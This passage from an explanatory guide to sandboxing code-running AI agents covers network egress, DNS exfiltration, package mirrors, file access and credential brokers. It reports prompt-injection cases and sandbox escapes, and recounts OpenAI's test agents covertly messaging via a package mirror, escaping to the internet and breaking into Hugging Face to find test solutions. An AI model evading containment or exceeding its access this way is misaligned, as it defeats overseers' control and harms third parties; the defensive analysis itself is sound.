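The newer version of Cowork avoids the problem for most users. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* states that sessions now run by default on Anthropic's servers, each in its own temporary sandbox. Existing desktop installations can still run tasks locally, but on individual plans this covers only tasks that users started on the device before 6 October 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM* warned in July that people who chose local execution remained exposed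 unless they hardened the set-up themselves.

Anthropic had a better case against an earlier report on the Windows version. SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) describes how the security company Armadin ran commands as root in Cowork's sandbox and removed its network restrictions. Anthropic replied that the attacker must already be running code on the user's computer. Cowork's virtual machine is meant to protect the computer from the agent, so an attacker who can already run code on the computer has less to gain from breaking into the virtual machine.

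Flaws that require code on the user's computer can still do harm. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-7574* (2026) lists another such flaw, on the Mac. Cowork started its virtual machine without checking whether anyone had altered the disk image, so an attacker could change the image once and have code run in every later session. Rapid7 tells users to upgrade.

### Are containers a security boundary?

Security engineers often say that containers are not a security boundary, and for a public service the evidence supports them. Flaws that let an ordinary user become root appear in Linux regularly, and one may be enough for an attacker to escape a container if the container's filter leaves it reachable. Anyone with an account on the chart service can wait for the next flaw to become public. Yomtov expects working attack code within hours, while an operator with many hosts may need days to update and restart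 them all. AWS, Ant and Microsoft Azure have all adopted containers with separate kernels for customers who don't trust each other, according to Wu and colleagues.

The saying goes too far if taken literally, because a container does stop hostile code that has no kernel flaw to use, such as a planted instruction to read a neighbour's files or a package that searches the disk for credentials. An operator can harden the container with a user namespace, few capabilities, a strict seccomp filter and no shared host folders, and can patch the kernel promptly. Such a container runs at nearly full speed on any Linux machine. It would have protected a user's files better than Cowork's virtual machine did against an attacker who had the guest-kernel flaw, provided the container's filter blocked access to that flaw.

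The disagreement is mainly about what else one kernel flaw would expose. Suppose a company gives each customer a separate virtual machine and runs that customer's agent in a container inside it. An escape from the container reaches only that customer's virtual machine, so a hardened container is a sensible inner layer. If the company instead ran a thousand customers' containers on one kernel, a single escape could expose all of them.

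Because the chart service runs programs for strangers, it should give each session its own gVisor sandbox or microVM. On rented virtual machines, gVisor is usually the better choice because it avoids running one virtual machine inside another. On physical servers, or with a provider that already supplies a microVM for each session, the microVM offers stronger separation and a real Linux kernel. Drawing charts needs no GPU and is mostly calculation, so either design is fast enough. In both, the interpreter should run without root privileges, and the operator should copy `sales.xlsx` into the sandbox rather than share the folder that holds it.

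## What should the code be able to reach on the network?

If the sandbox has an open network, a program can steal the revenue figures in `sales.xlsx` without escaping from gVisor or a microVM. A planted instruction can lead the model to write code that sends the figures to any server on the internet. An open network also lets a hostile package fetch commands from its author, and lets a malicious user attack other people's websites from the operator's addresses. The operator therefore needs separate rules for egress, the traffic that leaves the sandbox.

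### Start with no network

The chart service can run without a network. Its image already contains the libraries, and the operator's server can copy the spreadsheet in and the chart out through the control channel it uses to send commands.

Other agents have to clone a repository, query a database or call an AI model. *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* (Tuttle, 2026) describes the hosting company Vercel's sandbox product and recommends granting only the connections a job requires. For example, an agent that saves its results to one storage bucket should be able to reach that bucket but not the rest of the cloud provider's network.

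Before allowing a new destination, the operator should check whether something outside the sandbox could do the task. Suppose the chart service starts converting foreign revenue into euros. The operator's server could fetch exchange rates from a public site, `rates.example.com`, once a day and place them in each sandbox as a file. The model's program would then not need to reach the site itself, so the code would gain no new way to send data out.

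Access can also be temporary. Vercel's sandbox lets developers change the network rules while it runs, so they can install packages, close the network for the untrusted code and, as Vercel suggests, reopen it to deliver results once the user approves. But an example in *Sandbox firewall*, Vercel's documentation for this feature, leaves the network fully open until it has installed npm packages and then downloaded a dataset. A hostile package could leave a process running that reads the dataset as it arrives and sends it out. It would be safer to close the network after the installation and then allow only the storage bucket that holds the dataset.

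Vercel's sandbox has unrestricted internet access unless the developer sets a network policy. Setting the policy when creating the sandbox ensures that no code runs without it. If the policy changes later, the operator's server should confirm that the change has taken effect before loading any private data.

### What a filter can check

When a program opens `https://rates.example.com/latest`, it first looks up the IP address for `rates.example.com` in the domain name system (DNS). It then connects to that address and begins to set up encryption with a protocol called TLS. During this setup, it sends the server's name in an unencrypted field called the Server Name Indication (SNI). Finally, it sends the encrypted HTTP request. A filter can act at any of these steps.

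| What the filter checks | What it can control | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| IP address | Connections of any kind to that address | Which of the sites at that address the program wants |
| Name lookup | Which names the program can look up | Connections to an address the program already has |
| TLS server name | Encrypted connections to a named server | The content of the request |
| Full HTTP request | Single actions, such as reading one page | What the server does after accepting the request |

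Vercel chose to filter by TLS server name. Its chief technology officer, who posts as cramforce, said that code can get around a DNS filter by using a fixed IP address, and that an IP filter is too coarse because one address can host many domains. Many sandboxes use an HTTP proxy, a server that forwards web requests, but databases such as Postgres don't use HTTP. Programs also have to be configured to use the proxy.

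Hostile code can ignore a setting inside the sandbox that directs traffic to a proxy, so the operator has to block every route except the one through the proxy. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* describes a scale for rating agent sandboxes that gives controls that depend on the code's cooperation a strength of 1 out of 4. Vercel's firewall runs on the host, outside the microVM, so code that becomes root inside the microVM can't turn it off. Tuttle explains that Linux redirects all outbound TCP connections and DNS queries to this firewall.

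A filter that reads only the server name (SNI) can't check whether the encrypted request is for the same site. A program can put an approved name in the SNI and a different one in the request, a technique called domain fronting. If both sites share a hosting network that accepts the mismatch, the request reaches a site that isn't on the approved list. Vercel says many hosting networks refuse such requests, but its firewall does not block domain fronting by default. Docker gives the same warning about its agent sandboxes and describes the weakness as inherent to HTTPS proxying.

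Server-name filters also cover only some kinds of traffic. E2B, another sandbox provider, can filter by domain only for unencrypted web traffic on port 80 and TLS on port 443, according to its *internet access* documentation. The operator has to write rules by IP address for other ports. E2B also can't filter QUIC, a newer protocol that many websites use, by domain.

To control individual requests, the filter has to decrypt them. The sandbox's encrypted connection ends at the filter, which reads the request and forwards it to the real server over a new connection. This works only if programs trust a certificate authority supplied by the sandbox provider, so a program with its own list of trusted certificates needs extra configuration. Vercel decrypts traffic only for domains whose rules require it.

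A decrypting filter can also add a credential to approved requests, so the key never enters the sandbox. This makes the filter itself a target for attackers. PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk* reports that on 30 November 2026 Docker fixed a flaw that could disclose keys from such a proxy to unapproved destinations.

Small mistakes in the rules can make a filter let through traffic it should block. In Vercel's firewall, a rule that matches certain requests doesn't block the others, so an operator who wants to allow only `/latest` on the exchange-rate site has to add a final rule that rejects everything else. Vercel treats an empty allowlist as a ban on all traffic, but Tuttle reports that researchers have found sandboxes where an empty list allows everything.

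The filter and the program that makes the connection must also parse a hostname the same way. VPN Central's *Claude Code sandbox bypass could expose credentials and source code* describes a flaw in which they parsed it differently, so the filter approved one server and the operating system connected to another. A filter can avoid this by rejecting malformed names and making the connection itself, as Sandlock's supervisor does with addresses.

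### Data that leaves in a name lookup

A name lookup can carry data out of a sandbox even if the sandbox can't connect to anything else. The program sends the name to a resolver, a server that finds addresses for names. If the resolver doesn't have the address, it queries the server responsible for the domain, which the domain's owner controls. Hostile code can therefore put stolen data into a name under an attacker's domain, and the lookup will deliver it to the attacker. The reply can carry commands back.

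Researchers at the security company BeyondTrust demonstrated this on Amazon's AgentCore Code Interpreter. Its "Sandbox" mode was supposed to have no general network access but still resolved public names. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms*, instructions hidden in a CSV file influenced the Python code the agent wrote. That code then received commands and returned results through DNS, while the environment still reported that network access was disabled. A customer's delivery note in `sales.xlsx` could start a similar attack on the chart service.

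The interpreter's role, the set of permissions AWS gives it for other services, determined what the code could steal. The default role in Amazon's starter toolkit could include full access to the DynamoDB database service, access to every secret in the account's secrets store and read access to every storage bucket. The researchers listed buckets and extracted files containing credentials and personal data. A role limited to one bucket would have exposed far less through the same DNS channel.

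BeyondTrust reported the problem on 1 September 2025 and rated its severity 7.5 out of 10. AWS reproduced it and deployed a fix on 1 November, then withdrew the fix, according to VPN Central's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore sandbox bypass allows covert DNS C2 and data exfiltration*. AWS decided the behaviour was intended and changed its documentation to say that Sandbox mode permits name lookups. The Hacker News' *AI Flaws in Amazon Bedrock, LangSmith, and SGLang Enable Data Exfiltration* (2026) reports that AWS advises customers who need complete isolation to use VPC mode, which places the interpreter in the customer's own private network, and recommends a DNS firewall.

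AWS is right that Sandbox mode needs some DNS lookups, because it gives access to Amazon's storage service. But a resolver that answered only for that service's names should have been enough. The clearer documentation helps new customers, but those who had relied on the old description had to learn about the change and move.

Customers also need both parts of AWS's advice. *DNS Exfiltration From an Air-Gapped VPC* (Mikhalev, 2026) describes a test of an AWS private network with no internet gateway, outbound address translation or public address. A container workload and the machine it ran on could still resolve `example.com`, because every such network comes with a resolver that looks up public names. The lookups stopped only when a DNS firewall blocked them. Moving an interpreter to a private network without such a firewall could leave the original problem in place.

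The perimeter in the AgentCore case had a gap that operators know how to close, by refusing every lookup the job doesn't need. Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security company Acalvio, concluded from the case that perimeter controls are inadequate for agents that run code, but that is broader than the evidence supports.

Providers differ in how easily an operator can stop data from leaking through DNS. Vercel's `deny-all` setting blocks DNS along with everything else. E2B's firewall permits the public resolver at 8.8.8.8 by default, and E2B warns that allowing any public resolver leaves this kind of gap. A developer can remove all resolvers from the list, and approved websites will still work because E2B's filter reads the site's name from the web request and connects on the sandbox's behalf. A private resolver will also pass the data on unless the operator makes it refuse unapproved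 names.

### Cloud metadata and internal services

Some of the most sensitive destinations are inside the operator's own network. A machine rented from a cloud provider can usually contact a metadata service at a fixed address, often 169.254.169.254, to get information about itself. The service may also provide temporary credentials for the machine's role. Unless the operator blocks this address, sandboxed code on the machine may be able to request these credentials.

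This happened in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's August technical report, code that the agents ran on Hugging Face's machines collected temporary credentials from the metadata service. The agents could use one of these to identify themselves as the machine, but its permissions didn't let them read the wider system's secrets.

Internal databases, administration pages and monitoring tools often accept requests from any machine on the same network, because their developers assumed that only colleagues would be on it. The operator should block the code from reaching private address ranges, the metadata address, the host's own services and other customers' sandboxes, over both IPv4 and IPv6.

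Checking hostnames alone doesn't protect these destinations, because code can connect directly to an internal address, and the owner of a public domain can point it at one. Vercel's firewall therefore also checks the destination address, and it blocks a banned address range even if the domain is allowed.

If the agent needs an internal service, the operator should permit only that service's exact address. In Vercel's firewall, however, a policy that lists allowed address ranges but no domains leaves DNS unrestricted, even if every listed address is private. An operator who adds one internal database to a closed sandbox this way could reopen the DNS channel to the outside.

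### What one allowlist entry permits

A filter can work correctly and still let data out through an approved destination. In the earlier attack on Claude Cowork, a planted file made Claude upload a user's files to an attacker's account. The upload went through `api.anthropic.com`, which Cowork needs in order to work. The planted file contained a key for the attacker's own Anthropic account, and Claude used it to call the service's file-upload function. The proxy allowed the request because the destination was on its list.

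Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a list of places Claude could safely connect to. After the attack, it concluded that each entry grants access to every function available at that destination. For example, the entry that allowed questions to a model also allowed file uploads to anyone's account.

The repaired proxy passes a request to Anthropic's service only if the request carries that session's token, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks headers that would make the service fetch something from another address. Anthropic put the proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine because its servers could not tell a Cowork request from any other customer's. Code that gained root in the virtual machine could therefore interfere with the proxy, a risk that Vercel's firewall avoids by running on the host.

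The same reasoning applies to any service where strangers can hold accounts. An operator who allows `github.com` so that an agent can download code also allows uploads to an attacker's repositories. Docker warns that agents could send data out through user-generated content on such a domain. A storage provider's domain may include every customer's buckets. The operator can choose narrower hostnames, permit only particular requests or check which account a request uses.

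An approved server can also pass data on without offering an upload function. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) describes a certificate-handling flaw in Vercel Sandbox, based on research that the security startup AIR published in October. Code in the sandbox sent a specially made digital certificate to an approved server. When that server handled the certificate, it sent a request containing the data to a second server, which the attacker controlled. The sandbox's filter didn't block the transfer because the sandbox never contacted the attacker's server directly.

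AIR co-founder Niv Hoffman told Smalley that Vercel needed time because it did not yet know how to fix the flaw. Vercel did not immediately comment. AIR had found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw, but couldn't rule it out.

Until Vercel has a fix, developers can use `deny-all` for code that handles private data. If the code needs a connection, a filter that decrypts the traffic may help, because it makes its own connection to the server and doesn't need to forward a certificate from the sandbox. Filtering by server name can't stop an approved server from contacting other addresses, since the server sends that second request from its own network. The operator also has to check whether each server on the list can be made to do this.

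### Downloading only addresses already seen

An agent that works with public data often needs a file from a site that nobody could have allowlisted in advance. ChatGPT fetches such files with a separate download tool that runs outside the container. When Willison had it download a file from a server with logging enabled, the request came from a Microsoft cloud address.

Willison's earlier test showed that the tool accepts only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, so a hijacked model can't leak a revenue figure by adding it to an address. The rule works because an address that existed before the model read the private data can't contain that data.

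Willison thought this resembled a rule in Claude's web-fetching tool, which accepts only addresses that the user typed or that came from search results an attacker could not have influenced. If the tool accepted any address on any page the model had read, an attacker could publish a page with 1,000 links and learn something from which one the model fetched. Choosing among n links can convey up to log₂ n bits, so one download could reveal about 10 bits, enough for three digits of a revenue figure. Limiting the number of downloads reduces this leak, and ignoring links from untrusted pages removes it.

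Every tool that can send a request needs the same protection. Willison got ChatGPT's separate browsing tool to open a short address that ChatGPT had assembled. The tool's filter blocked a longer address containing the earlier prompts, but a monthly revenue figure would fit in a short one. The rule would also achieve nothing if code in the container had open network access, because a program could send the figure without using either tool.

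The download tool runs in the operator's or provider's network, so it should refuse internal addresses and check again whenever a website redirects it. Otherwise an address that looks public could lead it to a metadata service.

### How OpenAI's package mirror became a way out

OpenAI's July 2026 incident began in a research environment where agents could install packages but had no direct internet access. The containers got packages from an internal mirror, which OpenAI ran itself using JFrog's Artifactory software. Some workloads could also view web content through a controlled cache.

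The mirror had two weaknesses even before the agents found a flaw in its software. First, many runs shared a credential that let them write files as well as download packages, although OpenAI's timeline describes it as a reader credential. The mirror therefore connected runs that OpenAI meant to keep apart. Second, the mirror needed internet access to fetch packages from public registries, which made it a link between all of the runs and the internet.

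The trouble started on 8 May, when an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive, which it couldn't reach. It tried and failed to make the mirror fetch outside material, but wrote a file to the mirror in the process. Four days later, an agent that lacked a protein database left a note on the mirror asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes and answered, and agents came to use the mirror as a message board. They did this with the shared credential, without needing a software flaw.

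By 26 May, agents were using a flaw in Artifactory to send requests to outside servers through the mirror. In June they gained administrator rights over it. Late on 4 July their activity made the mirror unavailable, and OpenAI investigated as a result. Over the next two days OpenAI rebuilt the mirror, removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the kinds of requests agents could make.

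OpenAI resumed its tests of hacking ability on 7 July, and the next day agents reached the internet through the rebuilt mirror, using a previously unknown flaw. They could no longer leave notes as before, so they wrote messages in the names of folders they created. The fixes had closed the routes OpenAI knew about, but the mirror still accepted changes from the agents and could still connect to the outside.

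On 9 July, one agent became root on the virtual machine that enclosed its sandbox. When it tried to connect to the internet from there, OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it. The agent then got out through the mirror. The network controls had worked as a second layer after a compute boundary failed, but they made an exception for the mirror, which could make its own requests.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's production systems while looking for the solutions to their test tasks. They ran code on 41 production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Internal alerts on 19 July led OpenAI to connect its tests to the break-in on 20 July. OpenAI stopped the evaluation and initially denied all outbound access. It also required microVMs for the workloads and then removed Artifactory from the research environment.

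OpenAI announced a new design that blocks high-risk workloads from any internet access, including through another service, except to a cache for specific tasks. Two separate layers enforce the network rules, one at the sandbox and one across the whole cluster of machines. Neither a workload nor a compromised service should be able to change its own limits. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that sandboxes can still contact.

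The chief executive of Coder, which makes development environments, argues in the TechRadar article that the incident would have gone very differently with a properly configured sandbox. The argument is persuasive for the shared, writable credential, which OpenAI could have avoided without knowing of any flaw. Configuration couldn't have removed the unknown flaws in Artifactory, but independent limits on the mirror's own outbound traffic could have kept those flaws from giving agents general internet access.

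Operators of ordinary services should not expect the same behaviour from every agent. OpenAI ran these tests with safeguards disabled, and an unreleased research model did most of the damage. Customers also use the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but with more safeguards. OpenAI expects outside attackers to gain comparable abilities, so a mirror that serves sandboxes open to the public should be able to withstand a deliberate attack.

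### A safer package mirror

A safer mirror uses two servers. The first downloads approved packages from PyPI or npm after the waiting period for new releases and writes them to storage. The second serves packages from that storage to the sandboxes and has no internet connection. An agent that takes control of the second server can access public packages, which it could have downloaded anyway, but it still can't reach the internet.

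The server that provides packages to sandboxes should accept only requests to read the package index and download files, with no uploads, folder creation, plug-ins or account management available at the address sandboxes use. A small proxy in front of it can enforce the same restriction, so that one mistake in the mirror's own permissions doesn't make it writable. An operator who needs only Python packages can often serve them as plain files instead of running a large product such as Artifactory, which supports many package formats and administrative functions.

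Each session should get its own credential, which permits reading and expires when the session ends. The operator can then trace unusual requests to one session and cut it off without affecting the others. Even with separate credentials, agents can communicate if several sessions can write to the same place, so the mirror also has to be read-only.

A sandbox should be able to request a package by name and version but never give the mirror a web address to fetch. If the operator wants to add new packages during a session, the mirror can check the name against the rules and build the address itself from a fixed registry host. It should refuse redirects to other hosts and reject packages whose instructions point to code elsewhere.

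The fetching server needs its own firewall, on a different machine, that allows connections only to the registry and blocks internal services and the metadata address. Anthropic's point about allowlists applies here too, because registries accept uploads, and an attacker who controlled the fetching server could publish stolen data as a package. PyPI uses separate hostnames for uploads and downloads, so a hostname filter can block uploads. npm uses the same hostname for both, so the filter has to read the full request and allow only downloads.

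Sessions should still verify the packages they receive against hashes from a source outside the mirror. OpenAI's agents replaced a trusted container image in Artifactory's cache with one they controlled, although OpenAI found no evidence that any workload had run it. Hashes from a mirror can't be trusted after someone has taken it over, but an installer that checks packages against a lock file from elsewhere would reject an altered one.

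This arrangement requires a second server. A coding agent that requests an unusual package may also have to wait for the fetching server to check and store it, or do without it for that session. An operator can reduce the delays by fetching the most popular packages and their dependencies in advance.

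## Which files and credentials should the code be able to see?

Even without internet access, hostile code can read, alter or delete everything in its sandbox, so the operator has to decide which files and keys to put there.

Agents also damage files without an attacker's help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Prompt injection was a cause in 21 of them, and the model chose a wrong action in 130. One agent tried to delete a file named `~` and deleted the user's home folder, because the command line reads `~` as shorthand for that folder. In 207 of the reports, the agent did harm or somebody demonstrated an attack. Of these, 44% involved overwriting, 39% deletion and 17% leaked secrets. 42% of the 207 reached beyond the project folder. People mostly report striking failures, so these figures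 don't show how often agents do damage.

### A minimal file view

The chart service's code needs Python, its libraries, the user's spreadsheet and a place to write files. The operator can provide the system and libraries as a read-only image, add one writable workspace with a copy of `sales.xlsx`, and share nothing else. With a read-only image, hostile code can't replace pandas with an altered copy that later programs in the session would load. Anthropic suggests keeping a temporary workspace in memory, so that it disappears when the container stops.

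An agent on a user's own computer usually has to work on real folders, so the sandbox mounts them, making them appear inside it. Claude Cowork can mount a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion.

A read-only mount protects files from changes but still exposes any secrets in them. Project folders often contain a `.env` file of keys, which developers keep out of Git. Docker's *Isolation layers* warns that an agent can read such files even through a read-only mount. Anthropic tells administrators to share the folders people work in, not the home folder, which holds login keys and start-up files.

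Banning deletion does not fully protect files either, because a program can destroy their contents by overwriting them. In Zhong and colleagues' reports, overwriting was more common than deletion.

### Links that lead out of the folder

A symbolic link is a file that redirects to another path. A project from a stranger may contain a link that looks like an ordinary local file but leads outside the project folder. If a sandbox checks only the link's own path, it approves the access, and the operating system then follows the link. The sandbox must follow every link to the real location and then check that location. It should also open exactly the file it checked, in case another process changes the link in between.

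Wiz's *GhostApproval* describes this flaw in six coding assistants. In several of them, the approval prompt named the link instead of its target, so users thought they were approving a change to a project file while the agent edited a file elsewhere. Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed their products. Augment and Windsurf had acknowledged the reports but had not released fixes when Wiz published its findings in July 2026.

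Anthropic rejected the report because the user had trusted the folder and approved the edit. It later told Wiz that it had added a warning about links in Claude Code 2.1.32, nine days before the report. But Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected, so the two accounts conflict. Anthropic's original argument is also weak, because users can't meaningfully approve an edit when the prompt hides which file it affects. Wiz recommends that assistants show the real target, warn if it is outside the project, and write nothing before the user agrees.

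Resolving paths doesn't help with hard links, because a hard link is another name for the same file and has no target path to follow. Docker warns that an agent can use a hard link in a writable workspace to read and change a file outside it, and that Docker's path rules don't catch this.

The chart service avoids these problems with its input by copying `sales.xlsx` into the sandbox. But hostile code could replace the output, `chart.png`, with a link to a file on the operator's server, so the server should refuse links and collect only an ordinary file.

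The agent must not be able to expand its own file access. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-50548 Detail*, Cursor's sandbox let each command write to its working directory, but the agent could choose that directory and so gain write access elsewhere. Cursor fixed this in version 3.0.

### Changes that the user can keep or drop

In a copy-on-write workspace, programs read the original files, but their changes go to a separate layer. If a program edits `sales.xlsx`, it reads the edited version from then on, while the original stays intact. Afterwards, the user or operator merges the changes, discards them or keeps them for inspection. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) reports that creating such a layer took under 350 microseconds and merging small changes took under a millisecond.

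Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that also saves a snapshot after each command, so the agent can see what the command changed and undo the changes. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. The agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the damage looked like part of the task, but the user could still reject it before the merge. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded 99% of the time both with and without YoloFS, and they interrupted the user less often with it.

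The user has to be able to understand the changes. Version-control tools show changes to code line by line, but an `.xlsx` file is compressed, so a comparison of its raw bytes is unreadable. *StagedWorkspace* (2026) presents a system for office work that keeps a parsed copy of each document and a list of proposed edits for review. It also records a hash of the file each edit started from, which can reveal whether someone else has changed the file since.

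A copy-on-write workspace still needs network rules, because dropping a layer can restore the spreadsheet but can't take back revenue figures that a program has already sent to a stranger.

### Files that outside programs trust

Code can affect the host without breaking its sandbox. It can write a file in its workspace that a program outside the sandbox later reads as configuration or runs with the user's full permissions. In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) describe seven flaws that their company, Pillar Security, found in four coding agents. Four of the flaws, listed first in the table, worked this way.

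| Class of flaw | Product | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Editor's Python extension ran an interpreter that the agent could alter | Cursor | Fixed |
| Editor's Git extension trusted Git settings in a folder that the sandbox rules didn't recognise | Cursor | Fixed |
| Editor ran commands from a hook file in the workspace | Cursor | Fixed |
| Editor ran a task that the agent had defined | Google Antigravity | Downgraded as hard to exploit |
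| A Git command skipped approval because of its name, whatever its arguments | OpenAI Codex | Fixed; OpenAI paid a bounty |
| The agent could give orders to Docker, which runs outside the sandbox | Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | Fixed |
| The macOS sandbox allowed everything it did not explicitly forbid | Google Antigravity | Downgraded as hard to exploit |

Google reasoned that an attacker must first persuade a developer to trust a malicious project. That is true but not much of an obstacle, because developers open strangers' projects every day. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reported in July that Google had not patched either flaw. Pillar has a commercial interest in its findings because it sells a product that monitors such hand-offs, but the other vendors' fixes support them.

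The hook flaw resembles the earlier one in Claude Code, which Anthropic fixed by not reading a project's settings until the user agreed to trust the folder. Anthropic advises other developers to treat opening a project or loading its configuration like a request from the internet.

Waiting for the user to trust a folder before running its hooks would not have been enough in Cursor. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-48124* (2026), the agent could create the hook file itself, and Cursor would run the file's commands when the agent finished its turn. The user might have trusted the folder long before then. An editor should therefore ask the user again whenever the agent creates or changes a file that can start a command, or prevent the agent from writing such files.

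Pillar Security's *The Hook Was Already in the Workspace* proposes asking whether anything outside the sandbox will later execute a file. Many ordinary project files can be executed this way, including build scripts, editor tasks, automated test settings, and Git hooks, which are scripts that run when a developer saves or uploads changes. A list of protected names is useful but incomplete, as the flaw with the unrecognised Git folder showed. It is safer to run the programs that read these files inside the same sandbox as the agent.

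Alternatively, the agent can work on a private copy. In Docker's clone mode, it edits a clone of the project inside a microVM, and the user's project doesn't change until the user fetches and merges the agent's work. The user still has to review that work before running it, as carefully as a stranger's contribution. If the agent edits a shared folder directly instead, the user also has to check Git hooks separately, because they don't appear in Git's usual list of changes.

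The chart service has a simpler solution because its server needs only a picture. It can collect `chart.png`, confirm that it is an image of reasonable size, and ignore the rest of the workspace. If the service later returns edited spreadsheets, it should remove macros because the user's spreadsheet program might run them. Files kept for later sessions pose a similar risk to the agent that reads them.

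### Keeping keys outside the sandbox

Suppose the chart service lets shop owners connect their online shops instead of uploading a spreadsheet. The shop platform at `shop.example.com` requires a token with each request. If the operator puts this token in the sandbox, any program there can read it. A thief could then use it from anywhere until it expired or somebody revoked it.

A credential broker keeps the token outside the sandbox. The broker is often a proxy, as in Docker's *Manage credentials*. The sandbox gets a placeholder, which the model's program puts in its request. The proxy on the host checks that the request is going to an approved domain, replaces the placeholder with the real token, and forwards the request over an encrypted connection.

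The token can still come back in the reply, for example if the shop's server repeats the request in an error message. For secrets that users define themselves, Docker's proxy searches replies for the secret, including in common encodings, and masks it. Docker warns that this filter can miss a secret that a service has split up or transformed. Docker also tells users to keep any helper program that fetches secrets out of folders the agent can write to, because the helper runs on the host.

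The healthcare system in *Caging the Agents* uses a similar proxy. An audit had found keys in start-up scripts, workspace files and configuration files that every account could read. The proxy now holds the keys and limits the destination, size and frequency of requests.

If a proxy only adds a token, it will forward any request to the approved site. A broker can instead offer specific actions. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a prototype that checks each request against a fixed format before carrying it out. For the chart service, the broker might offer a single action, "get order totals between two dates". The code then couldn't change prices or read customers' addresses, even if the token permitted both.

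### What a hijacked session can still do

A broker prevents hijacked code from stealing a key, but the code can still misuse the key by making any request the broker would approve while the session lasts. If the broker forwards all read requests to the shop, the code can download every customer's name and address, although the chart needs only monthly totals. If the broker also forwards changes, the code can alter prices or issue refunds.

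The same applies to SSH keys, which developers use to log in to servers and sign their work. By default, Docker's sandboxes connect to the program on the host that holds these keys. The keys stay on the host, but any process in the sandbox can use them to log in or sign. A developer who doesn't need this connection should turn it off.

The operator can limit misuse by giving each session its own narrow token. Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the host's password store and gives the virtual machine a session token with fewer rights. Anthropic can revoke this token without revoking the user's own credentials. The broad default role in Amazon's AgentCore toolkit illustrates the risk of omitting such limits.

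An agent that delegates work should pass on only part of its rights. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) presents a broker of about 160 lines of Python that issues signed, short-lived tokens. An agent can add restrictions to a token but can't remove any, and a stolen token doesn't work for another agent. The broker blocked all four kinds of attack in the paper's tests, including token theft and a compromised sub-agent, while an ordinary set-up blocked none. The same team built the broker and the tests, so the result is weak evidence that the broker would stop other attacks.

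A short token lifetime helps mainly if the token leaks out of the sandbox. In a hijacked session, a program can download thousands of orders in the minutes before the token expires, so narrow permissions and a cap on requests matter more there.

The broker can require approval for rare actions with serious consequences. *SUDP* (2026) describes a protocol in which even a fully hijacked agent can only propose operations that use a secret, and each one needs explicit authorisation. This would suit refunds, but not every request for order totals, because users who see many prompts tend to approve them automatically.

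### Splitting a task into stages

An operator can split a task into stages so that no stage has all three parts of the lethal trifecta: private data, untrusted content and outside communication.

Willison's dual-model pattern from 2023 uses one model to plan the task and call tools, and a second model without tools to read untrusted text, which the first model never sees. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, also tracks where each piece of data came from, so the system can refuse to send out a value from a private file.

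Both designs need something to enforce the separation, and Wang and Zheng built Sandlock's pipelines for this purpose. Each stage runs in its own sandbox, with its own file and network rules, and passes its output to the next stage through a one-way pipe. If an attacker takes over one stage, the kernel still blocks that stage from using the other stages' files and connections.

Suppose a user of the chart service asks for monthly revenue in euros, with late deliveries shown separately. The agent needs exchange rates from the internet, and it has to read the delivery notes to find out which orders were late. The operator could split the task like this:

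| Stage | What it can read | Network | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch rates | No user data | Exchange-rate site only | Rates for all currencies, as numbers |
| Sort delivery notes | Delivery notes only | None | "Late", "on time" or "unclear" for each order |
| Draw chart | Revenue, rates and labels | None | A picture |

The first stage fetches rates for every currency because requesting particular ones would reveal something about the shop's business. The second stage processes the customer's notes, which contain planted instructions, and the third processes the revenue figures. Neither stage has access to the other's input, so the instructions can't make the second stage leak the figures. The operator's server then sends the picture to the user who asked for it, so no model chooses the recipient.

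A hijacked second stage can still mislabel orders and make the chart wrong. Wang and Zheng point out that Sandlock limits what each stage can do, but not what it writes into the pipe. If the second stage could pass on free text, it could forward the planted instructions to the third stage's model. The operator should therefore check between stages that the output contains only the permitted labels or numbers.

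In the chart service, each stage would need its own gVisor sandbox or microVM, so the operator would have to start more sandboxes and copy data between them. Most requests, such as a chart of revenue by month, don't need the split because they use neither the internet nor the delivery notes.

Some tasks can't be split this way. If a user asks the agent to look up each customer's industry online and add it to the table, every search contains a name from the private file. An agent that answers email has to read a stranger's message to learn which private information to send back. A coding agent may need to search the web for an error message from private code, read the answer and try again, perhaps dozens of times. Wang and Zheng leave the developer to find a safe split, and Sandlock can't check whether one exists.

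For these tasks, the operator has to accept some risk of a leak and limit how much could leak. The customer look-up could go through a broker that sends only company names to one search service and caps the number of searches. A planted instruction could then make the agent misuse those searches, but the agent could not upload the whole spreadsheet. For the email agent, the user could approve each reply after seeing the recipient and the exact text. If even a small leak would be unacceptable, the agent should not do the task.

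## How much computing time, memory, disk and money should a session get?

A program that can read only `sales.xlsx` and has no network connection can still take down the chart service by using up the host's resources. For example, the model might accidentally join two 50,000-row tables on a column that holds the same value in every row. Each row then matches all 50,000 rows of the other table, so the result has 2.5 billion rows. Without a limit, this one request could use all the host's memory and end other customers' sessions.

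### What a session can use up

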